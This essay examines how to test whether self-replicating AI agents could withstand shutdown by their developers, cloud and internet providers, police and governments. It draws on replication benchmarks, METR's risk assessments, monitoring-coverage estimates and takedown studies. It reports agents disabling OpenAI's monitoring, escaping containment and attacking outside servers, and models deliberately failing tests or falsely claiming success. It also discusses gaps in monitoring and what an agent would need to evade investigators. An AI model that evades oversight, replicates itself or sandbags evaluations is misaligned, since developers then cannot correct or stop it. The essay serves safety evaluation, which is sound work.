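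An agent usually has far more targets in a test than it would outside one. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours in Palisade's simulator, which assumes an unlimited supply of targets. This implies that the number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes. At that rate, an agent that could reach only 1,000 suitable machines would run out in less than nine hours. Scarcity could also change which agent does best. Opus 4.6 succeeded most often in Palisade's test, but the agent built on the small Qwen3.6-27B needed only one graphics processor, so it might find more places to run.

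Most trials end as soon as a copy responds, so they can't show slow losses. If each copy of one agent has a 5% chance per day of being shut down, and each copy of another has a 0.5% chance, a single copy of the first would have a 21% chance of still running after 30 days, compared with 86% for the second. In a two-hour trial, the chances of a shutdown would be about 0.4% and 0.04%, and a tester would need a thousand trials or more to see the difference. A short trial can also be too harsh. A copy that needs three hours to set itself up fails a 40-minute test, but it would have time to finish on a server that nobody checks for a week.

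### How far a pass should change an estimate

For these reasons, agents that would survive a defender and agents that wouldn't may score almost the same when there is no defender. A pass is then weak evidence that an agent would survive one, as the following example shows. In this example, an agent is robust if it is capable of robust persistence, and fragile if it isn't. Suppose that 10% of agents are robust, that robust agents pass a replication test 95% of the time, and that fragile agents pass it 80% of the time.

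Out of 1,000 agents, 100 are robust, and 95 of them pass. The other 900 are fragile, and 720 of them pass. The chance that an agent is robust, given that it passed, is therefore:

P(robust | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.095 ÷ 0.815 ≈ 11.7%

A pass raises the estimated chance that an agent is robust only from 10% to 11.7%. A failure changes it much more, lowering it to 2.7%, because only 5 of the 185 agents that fail are robust.

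The value of a pass depends on the ratio of the robust agents' pass rate to the fragile agents' pass rate, which here is only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. The table keeps the robust agents' rate at 95% and varies the fragile agents' rate.

| Fragile agents that pass | Chance of being robust after a pass | Chance of being robust after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 11.7% | 2.7% |
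| 50% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 67.9% | 0.6% |

A pass is informative only if fragile agents usually fail the test, and the obvious way to get such a test is to add a defender. Making the copying task harder without adding a defender would also lower the fragile agents' pass rate, but it might lower the robust agents' rate just as much.

Repeating the easy test helps less than it might seem. If the runs were independent and fragile agents failed one in five, ten passes in a row would raise the estimate from 10% to 38%. If fragile agents failed only one run in ten, the same passes would raise it to just 16%. As models improve and copying becomes routine for all of them, a pass will provide almost no evidence about robustness.

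### The dispute over Palisade's result

Palisade's 2026 experiment led to a public disagreement about how much it means when a model passes a test against easy targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert, told The Guardian that many of the test environments were "like soft jelly", according to Futurism. O'Reilly thought the result might look far less frightening in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring, because sending 100 gigabytes to every newly hacked machine would be very noticeable. O'Reilly still valued the research and considered it probably the first demonstration of a model exploiting flaws to copy itself onto a new server.

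Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, later made a similar objection to Anthropic's device study. Nolan reports that Kurtzer called it "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents were explicitly told to spread, and the target machines required no login.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, was much more worried about the 2026 result. He told The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's researchers agree that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports their view that the rise from 6% to 81% within a year matters more than the current limitations.

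O'Reilly's reading fits the experiment better. Nearly all of the improvement came after the break-in, so it wasn't a trend in overcoming defences. The takedown rate was zero throughout, so extending the trend can't show when shutdown would become impossible. Ladish's conclusion also depends on defenders improving more slowly than agents, and The Decoder points out that AI is helping defenders too.

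The trend weakens O'Reilly's point about file size. The smaller of Palisade's two Qwen models replicated more often than the larger one, and copying a smaller model creates less traffic to notice. Monitoring also protects only the networks that have it. Ladish is probably right that copying will soon stop being the hard part for an agent, and its survival will then depend mostly on what defenders do.

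### Why a capable agent may fail

An agent's failure is weak evidence of inability if the tester gave it a poor chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the preparation needed to give a model a fair chance. METR's staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run six attempts at each task in a larger, separate set, and check whether the model had enough budget to finish. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A tester who uses one untested prompt and a basic scaffold may conclude that an agent can't do a task it could have done after a few days of adjustments to the setup.

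Sandboxes can also lack resources that an agent would have outside, such as search engines, current documentation and software downloads. Human help may be the most important omission. The institute concluded that its models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system "without human enablers", and an accomplice who opened an account for the agent would remove some of those barriers. A test of an agent working alone therefore can't show that it would fail with help from a willing owner.

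Some models fail because they recognise the test or dislike the task. Besides the refusals and false reports of success in RepliBench, the institute saw models skip parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious and end runs early despite instructions not to. In the worked example, suppose a fifth of the agents that would have passed fail for reasons like these. The estimate after a pass stays at 11.7%, because both pass rates fall by the same proportion, but the estimate after a failure rises from 2.7% to 6.9%.

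The effect is much worse if only the most capable agents hold back. Suppose fragile agents never fail on purpose, but half of the robust agents that would have passed do so because they recognise the test. An agent that fails then has a 22.6% chance of being robust, more than double the starting figure. This assumption is extreme, but milder versions would also weaken the inability argument. A tester therefore has to read the transcripts of failed runs to see whether the agent tried.

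### How quickly a failure goes out of date

Even a well-founded finding of failure applies only to the model tested. When the institute published RepliBench, it already expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because image generation had advanced since the test.

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how quickly other failures become outdated. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

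Suppose an agent can't set up a lasting deployment because the job would take a skilled person four times as long as the agent's horizon. Two doublings would close that gap, so a new model could be expected to succeed about half the time after roughly seven months. More generally:

months until a 50% success rate = 3.6 × log₂(task length ÷ present horizon)

The result is only as precise as the time horizon it relies on. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom, a difference of about a year of progress at the current rate. The doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by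 less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress. A tester can therefore be fairly sure that a finding of failure will go out of date, but not exactly when.

A 27-hour time horizon describes how difficult a task is. METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can act alone, so it doesn't show that an agent can keep itself running for 27 hours. The tasks also have no opponent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of the tasks in its original study involved interacting with other autonomous agents, and that very few punished mistakes. Time horizons are therefore a better guide to how soon agents will overcome failures at copying and upkeep than to how soon they will withstand a defender. Dealing with a defender may depend more on judgement, where progress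 has been slower. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Some critics think the benchmark exaggerates progress even on ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI completes inside companies are much shorter than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* offers some support. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far less than a 27-hour horizon would suggest. They succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models, probably the category closest to setting up a copy. But the 46% figure was up from 23% in March, so even on real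 work, a failure in the spring could be out of date by the autumn.

A test result showing that a public model failed may already be out of date when it is published, because developers have stronger models that they haven't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic covered three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anyone arguing that a developer's own systems couldn't survive a shutdown attempt therefore needs tests of its unreleased models, and the developer has to repeat those tests whenever it trains a stronger one.

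## The developer as the defender

The company that trained an agent is usually the first defender the agent would face. It is also the strongest defender while the agent runs on the company's computers, because the company controls the hardware, the accounts and the model. It loses most of that control once copies of the agent and its weights are running elsewhere.

METR judged that in early 2026, agents inside four leading AI companies could not have kept a rogue deployment running if the company had made a determined effort to stop it. This is probably the most direct published assessment of an agent's chances against its developer. However, METR inferred this judgment from other evidence and lists no trial in which a company tried to shut down a rogue deployment.

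### What only the developer can do

An agent running inside an AI developer's systems needs the developer's permission for almost everything it does. The developer can cancel the keys the agent uses to reach models, files and other machines. The agent's programs run as jobs on shared computers, where staff can stop any job without the agent's cooperation. Staff can also compare the running jobs with a list of approved ones. This makes it easy to find a job that occupies hundreds of processors and has no owner, but a small one may look like an experiment that somebody forgot to end.

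Before any copy exists, the developer can also restrict who can read the weights and how much data can leave its network. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and the developer can store that text and search it for plans. A cloud provider that rents a server to an agent sees at most what the programs on that server do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as weight security, sandboxes, reviews of code changes and automatic classifiers. A blocking measure can prevent a copy of the agent from starting. If staff only read the logs the next day, the copy may already have been running for a day. This delay matters little if the copy still depends on the developer's computers, but it matters a great deal if the copy has moved to computers outside the developer's control.

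The table shows what each action can achieve, depending on where the copies run.

| Developer's action | Copies on the developer's computers | Copies elsewhere that call the developer's model | Copies elsewhere with their own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel keys | Cuts off files, models and other machines | Disables every copy that uses those keys | Removes any remaining access to the developer's systems, but the copies keep running |
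| Stop jobs | Ends the copies | Ends the model's part of the work | No effect |
| Audit computers and logs | Can find the copies | Can find their requests to the model | May show how the weights left, but not where they are now |
| Restrict the weights | Prevents new copies of the model | Keeps the copies dependent on the developer | Too late for these copies |
| Read the reasoning | Possible | Possible | Impossible without access to the new machine |

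To disable copies that call its model, the developer first has to distinguish their requests from its customers'. It cannot disable copies that run on their own weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar reason in July 2025 for delaying a model that anyone would be able to download. According to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, he wrote that the company could not take the model back after releasing it. A developer also cannot take back weights that are copied without its permission. It can tell others what to look for, but cloud providers, internet providers and the police would have to remove the copies.

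### METR's judgement of early 2026

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the group's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden one "of significant scale against an active investigation by the company" or made one robust to a high-priority effort to shut it down.

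These conclusions don't rule out a small deployment that lasts because nobody is investigating. They specify the defender and how hard it is trying, which most replication tests don't, but they give no length of time. A deployment that survived three days of a high-priority effort to remove it might do serious harm even if the company eventually succeeded.

To assess agents' abilities, METR used the companies' descriptions of how they used agents, and ran six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks. It also considered public information about how AI performs in real work, and what was notably absent from the record. Agents did best when progress was easy to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed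 some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

An agent facing an investigation would need all three of these weaker abilities. It would have to decide how many copies to risk, avoid drawing attention to them, and anticipate what the investigators would check next. It would also get little feedback. Tests can show an agent whether the software it rebuilt works, but an agent whose copies are still running can't easily tell whether the investigators have missed them or are still gathering evidence. Skill at rebuilding software is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would evade an investigation.

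Other evidence concerned the chance of catching an agent early. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. It based this on the models' architecture, on four benchmarks that the models attempted without reasoning, and on statements that the companies had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had covered the researcher's own notes. A model can't keep its notes private in the same way, so METR thought that the models of the time would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

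That exercise was the closest thing to a contest in METR's evidence, but it tested whether monitors would notice an agent, not whether staff could remove copies already running. One challenge task was to hack METR's own infrastructure, but that is also different from surviving a search. METR lists no exercise in which an agent started a rogue deployment and a company's staff tried to end it. The conclusion about shutdown is therefore an inability argument, based on the agents' weaknesses and the company's strengths.

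The argument is fairly convincing for agents running on the company's own computers, where even a skilled agent can't stop staff from switching off the machines. It shouldn't be extended to agents that have copied their weights to computers outside the company, because the company would have few of the means that make it a strong defender.

METR did not expect the conclusion to hold for long, writing that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they grew more than fivefold between March and December 2026. Stealth and the ability to model adversaries may have improved at a different rate, and only a new assessment could show how much.

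### What METR's later reviews add

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached the same conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

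As agents improve, the case for low risk will therefore depend more on the safeguards, which METR trusted less. But the October review is much weaker evidence than the spring assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two studied OpenAI's monitoring with access to its internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The study did not test whether OpenAI could remove a rogue deployment. OpenAI has since confirmed that some agents built on newer models had switched off its monitoring,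 according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI: vulnerabilità nel sistema di monitoraggio AI*. In spring, METR thought this would be very hard, but it was judging earlier models, so a tester shouldn't rely on that view for current ones.

METR had much more access for its next published review of Anthropic, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Neither this review nor the OpenAI exercise repeated the assessment of rogue deployments, so the judgement about shutdown still rests on models from February and March.

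### When the developer starts looking, and what it can see

In its spring judgement, METR assumes the company is already investigating, but a real company first has to notice that something is wrong. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, the main activity began on 8 July, an internal OpenAI alert followed eleven days later on 19 July, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

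The effect of such a delay depends on the spawn rate. If each copy makes one new copy every ten days, a single copy becomes about three in eleven days. If each makes one a day, it becomes 2,048, if there are enough machines. A tester therefore has to state whether the developer starts out knowing about the agent, suspecting a problem, or working as normal. If the developer is fully alert from the start, the trial measures how well the developer removes copies, but not how long it would have taken to notice them.

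The tester also has to state which logs the developer can read. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* gives an estimate that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents whose models matched or exceeded GPT-5.5. If we simplify by assuming that each copy independently has the same 75% to 94% chance of being monitored, the chance that three copies all go unmonitored is at most 1.6%. With ten copies, the chance that at least one goes unmonitored is between 46% and 94%. A developer with these logs would probably learn that a lineage exists, but it could easily miss the last copy.

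Gaps in monitoring are unlikely to be independent. If the monitor doesn't cover a particular internal tool, it misses every copy of the agent that uses the tool. Even where the monitor covers an agent's activity, people may not recognise it as a problem. A tester should list the systems that the logs leave out as well as the overall percentage covered.

Old logs can help only if the developer searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set that contained the fourth. That incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, when it came across the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR. It then searched roughly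 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Because records can go unsearched for months, a tester should specify how far back the developer can search and how long a search takes.

### Staff, and the disruption the company will accept

Anthropic's larger search also shows why staffing has to include AI. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, the review would have taken one person about 77 working years. A developer that can use a capable model as a reviewer is a much stronger defender than one that relies on people alone, but only if the reviewer is reliable. The tester should say which model does the reviewing and whether it is also the model under test, since a model might share the agent's blind spots or be reluctant to report it.

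People still have to decide what to remove, and their number limits how fast they can work. Suppose a team can find and remove 20 copies a day, one at a time. Against a lineage in which each copy makes one new copy every ten days, the team can keep up until there are 200 copies:

largest lineage the team can contain = copies removed per day ÷ spawn rate = 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200

If each copy makes one new copy a day, a team that removes 20 copies a day can keep up with at most 20 copies. After an eleven-day delay, the team would easily remove the slower agent's three copies, but it would fall further behind the faster agent's 2,048 copies every day. The phrase "high-priority effort" could describe the same 20 removals a day in both cases. A common-cause takedown would change the result, since cancelling one shared key might stop all 2,048 copies at once. The size of the team therefore matters most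 when the copies have little in common.

A developer's most powerful common-cause takedown is to stop everything. Staff may struggle to pick out an agent's jobs among thousands of legitimate ones, but they don't need to if the company is willing to end them all. OpenAI has been willing to stop some of its work. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company halted development of its models twice in three months, in July and September, and expected to do so again. But pausing training is a smaller step than stopping every agent at work in the company or the paid service its customers use. A tester needs to know which of these the company would stop, for how long, and who can give the order at night.

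A company willing to shut down an agent also needs tools that work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the September pause to a model's escape from a restricted training environment and reports that the kill switch failed. If a tester assumes that every shutdown tool works, the trial will overestimate the developer's ability to stop the agent. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, favours slowing AI development now, until the security and governance exist to stop it later when it counts. Wiblin's introduction adds that Christiano thinks "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds.

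With these details filled in, METR's phrase could become a claim that a trial can check. For example, a tester might claim that an agent can't keep any copy running on the company's computers for seven days against ten engineers. The claim would specify that the engineers start with no warning, can search 90 days of logs with the help of a different model, and may stop any research job but not the customer service. An agent whose only surviving copy runs within the customer service would survive this trial, but it would fail against the same engineers if the company let them switch that service off for an hour.

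## Cloud providers, internet providers and police as defenders

Once an agent's copies run on computers outside its developer's control, somebody else has to remove them. Cloud companies, internet providers, police and governments can each do part of the job, but none of them can see every copy or act everywhere the copies run. There seems to be no published trial of any of them against a replicating AI agent, so the best available evidence comes from efforts to remove other things from the internet, such as infected cameras, phishing sites and criminal attack services. Most of these targets disappeared within days, but a minority lasted for weeks or came back.

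| Defender | What it can see | What it can do | How fast it acts | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Account holder, payments, processor use, amount of traffic | Suspend the account and switch off its servers | Minutes after a decision, but noticing may take weeks | Its own data centres |
| Internet provider | Which addresses a customer's connection exchanges data with | Quarantine or disconnect the customer | Hours to days after a report | Its own customers' connections |
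| Police | Complaints, seized records, data that a court orders companies to hand over | Seize servers and web addresses, arrest people | Often months of preparation, then one sudden action | The national border, unless another country helps |
| Government | Intelligence and whatever companies report | Order a company to withdraw a service | Within hours in one 2026 case | Companies and networks under its law |

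### What a cloud provider can see and stop

In the example of the small firm's rented server, the cloud provider knows who holds the account, which card pays for it, how heavily each machine is used and how much data it sends. The provider usually doesn't read what runs inside, partly because customers expect privacy. A model at full load looks much the same whether a start-up or a rogue agent is using it, so providers are much better at noticing customers who don't pay or who attack other machines than an agent that pays its bills and causes no trouble.

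The provider can normally suspend a misbehaving account under its contract, without going to court. Suspension takes minutes and stops every copy of the agent on the account. Finding a reason to suspend is the slow part, as it was in the firm's case.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, fears that an agent could escape this kind of attention. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he describes an agent that has moved to an outside provider, where either the agent pays for the service or the people paying don't know it is there. "They can't unplug you," he says. The developer can't, but the provider can unplug any server it owns once it knows which one the agent is using.

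Identity checks make it harder for an agent to open a new account after losing the old one, and every model in the AI Security Institute's tests failed a simulated identity check. But a check confirms only who holds an account, and reveals little about what uses it afterwards. A provider that suspends one account may also never learn of copies of the agent at its competitors, so a tester should state whether the providers in a trial share what they find.

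### How long phishing sites last after a report

Phishing sites are fake pages that trick people into giving away passwords. Hosting companies and sellers of web addresses remove these sites in large numbers, so the removal times are a useful guide to how fast such companies act on a report. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses from a shared industry database. Their software visited each address every half hour and counted it as gone after three failed visits in a row.

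Half of the sites were gone within 5.46 hours, but the average lifespan was 54 hours and the longest was more than 38 days. If every site had faced the same constant risk of removal, a median of 5.46 hours would imply an average of only about 8 hours. Some sites must therefore have been much harder to remove than others, or nobody tried hard to remove them. A lineage survives as long as one copy does, so a defender's median removal time is a poor guide to how long the lineage would last.

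Lee and colleagues measured how quickly sites disappeared, but defenders don't cause every disappearance. Some criminals probably abandoned their own sites once they had collected enough passwords. About 3% of the sites also came back after the researchers had counted them as gone. Both problems probably make the defenders look faster than they were.

The count also starts only when somebody reports the site. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a study of phishing attacks on one brand's customers, found that defenders detected an attack an average of nine hours after the first victim's visit, and that the attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. More than two-fifths of a typical attack was over before defenders knew about it. Google Safe Browsing, the list of dangerous sites that Chrome, Firefox and Safari use, included only 18.4% of the addresses that Lee and colleagues followed, and took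 an average of 4.5 days to add those.

Sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifespan of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for sites that barely changed. The changes may have helped sites avoid removal, but this comparison can't show by how much, because only sites that had already lasted more than two days could be counted in the first group. The software checked sites every half hour, so it needed at least 50 hours to record 100 changes.

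### Quarantine by internet providers

An internet provider knows less than a cloud provider about what a machine is doing, but it controls the machine's connection. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) measured how effective this control is against Mirai, malicious software that takes over household devices such as routers and cameras. It reports a randomised trial at a European provider with several million customers.

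A security organisation sent the provider a daily report of infected customers. The researchers assigned each newly reported customer at random to quarantine, an email, or no notice for 14 days. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites, and trying to visit any other site led to a page explaining how to remove the infection. A device counted as clean only if it also stayed out of the infection data for a further 21 days. The researchers tracked the provider's business customers outside the randomised trial.

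| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine with notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine accounts for only 18 percentage points of the 92%. About three-quarters of the infections went away even when no notice was sent, probably in part because Mirai doesn't survive a restart and people switch household devices off and on. The groups were small, so the true gain from quarantine could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points.

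Business customers' infections lasted three times as long as those in the group that received no notice, perhaps because businesses restart their equipment less often. Owners rarely restart servers either, so the business figure is probably the better baseline for how long copies of an AI agent would last. The copies may last even longer, since one of the Fudan agents had set up its program to restart whenever it stopped.

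The trial included only infections that the provider knew about. On a typical day, the provider's report listed around a tenth of the infected devices that the researchers could detect by monitoring unused internet addresses. If the provider had quarantined only a tenth of all infected customers, and the rest had cleared their infections at the same rate as the group without notice, the overall clean-up rate would have risen only from 74% to 76%.

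Even with a 92% success rate against individual copies, a lineage has a fair chance of surviving. If each of ten copies independently had an 8% chance of lasting 14 days, there would be a 57% chance that at least one lasted that long. At the rate for customers without notice, that chance would be 95%. Both figures assume that the copies don't make more copies.

The quarantine was also sometimes full, and the provider then sent an email instead, which had no measurable effect. Customers could release themselves by explaining on a form how they had fixed the problem, but lost this option after two quarantines in 30 days. Çetin and colleagues doubt that quarantine will spread widely, because providers have little to gain from it. Noroozian, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, likewise describes it as effective but costly.

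Household internet providers were the right defenders against Mirai because 88% of the infected addresses belonged to their customers and only 0.2% to hosting companies. An agent that needs data-centre processors would probably run mostly at hosting companies and rarely in homes, so quarantining homes would achieve little. If models become able to run on cheap household devices, as Anthropic's device study suggests they might, household internet providers would again be important defenders.

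### Police seizures and what came back

Unlike companies, police can take over the machines that run a criminal network. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized control of the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' software on hacked computers. The infected computers took their instructions from those servers, so the police used the servers to send out an update that removed Emotet that April. This was a large common-cause takedown, but Emotet was spreading again by November.

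Researchers have measured the aftermath more closely for services that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Police in several countries have acted against these services since December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of website seizures using attack records, visits to the seized sites and conversations among users. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The returning sites lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. The first wave also reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but this reduction lasted six weeks at most.

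An earlier operation had a similar result. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes the seizure of 15 web addresses belonging to such services. One service had already registered a spare address, which was among the world's million most visited sites three days after the seizure. The seizure did not affect the outside machines that the services used to amplify their attacks, so the service needed only a new address to keep operating.

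*Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), by the Cambridge group behind the 2025 study, doesn't regard this as failure. It argues that the aim is less to destroy the market than to keep it from ever feeling stable, and that driving away casual customers would be a success in itself. That is reasonable for a business that depends on being easy to find. An AI agent could do without visitors, so losing them, the most lasting damage in the Cambridge data, might not hurt it at all. The speed of recovery is more relevant. The people behind the attack services were often still free and could rebuild them. If an agent were taken down, any surviving copy might be able to rebuild it.

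### Borders and legal powers

A court order generally binds people and property in the country that issued it. If a copy runs on a server abroad, police have to ask the authorities there to act, and a formal request can take months. Countries also differ over what counts as a crime and which cases deserve attention. In an operation made public in January 2025, the FBI used court warrants to delete a spying program called PlugX from more than 4,000 computers in the United States. French investigators had worked out how to make the program delete itself, but the FBI's warrants didn't cover computers in other countries.

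These powers deal mostly with crimes such as fraud and hacking, and an agent that rents a server honestly may not be breaking any law. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and finds binding requirements about stopping an AI system in only seven. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and a Korean law provides for the emergency shutdown of some services. None of the 40 fully explains how different parties should coordinate a shutdown or when the system may start again. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill, reached the US Congress in July 2026, but when Perez wrote in October, the US still had no federal law on stopping AI systems.

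Governments can still act quickly through other laws. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Full service resumed on 1 July.

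Such an order would quickly stop every copy of an agent that calls the company's model, but not copies with their own weights. A government would need authority over the companies that run the servers and networks to reach those. Perez proposes emergency powers to order a stop at the server and network level, and a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agent at every site where somebody could halt it.

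Defenders can lack the technical means to stop a system as well as the legal power. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. By their classification, nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly the technical means in cases involving agentic systems, and a person or body with the authority in cases of economic and informational harm. This is a rough guide at best, since hardly any of these incidents can have involved an agent that was copying itself. But it suggests that a new law would achieve little without the technical means to carry out its orders.

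### Finding out who is behind an attack

Defenders can sometimes stop an attack without identifying the attacker. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from and disclosed it three days before OpenAI's internal alert.

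Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers, but they ran on OpenAI's computers, where only OpenAI could stop them. Knowing the agents' source matters much more for stopping them where they run than for removing them from an affected server. It also matters for warning others. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models' activity might have affected them, and some may not have known to look for it until then.

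Attribution was also the first difficulty in a crisis game at RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour game, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's most senior security advisers. The game opened with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

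The players preferred incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue agent had launched it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They therefore looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also noted that the US government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information, and rated its ability to shut down the threatened systems as poor.

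Many players thought that a rogue agent on this scale might be nearly impossible to deal with. This shouldn't count as evidence about whether agents can survive, because the game's designers decided in advance how far the agents had spread, and nobody tried to remove one. The finding about attribution is more useful, because a trial in which the defender knows from the start that it is looking for an AI agent leaves out a delay that lasted a week in the game.

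### Last-resort measures

A second RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers what a government could do if ordinary takedowns had already failed. It assumes that an agent has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens human life on a large scale. It covers only measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect.

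One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Metal-clad buildings could reduce the pulse tenfold, so many data centres might keep working while power grids failed. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

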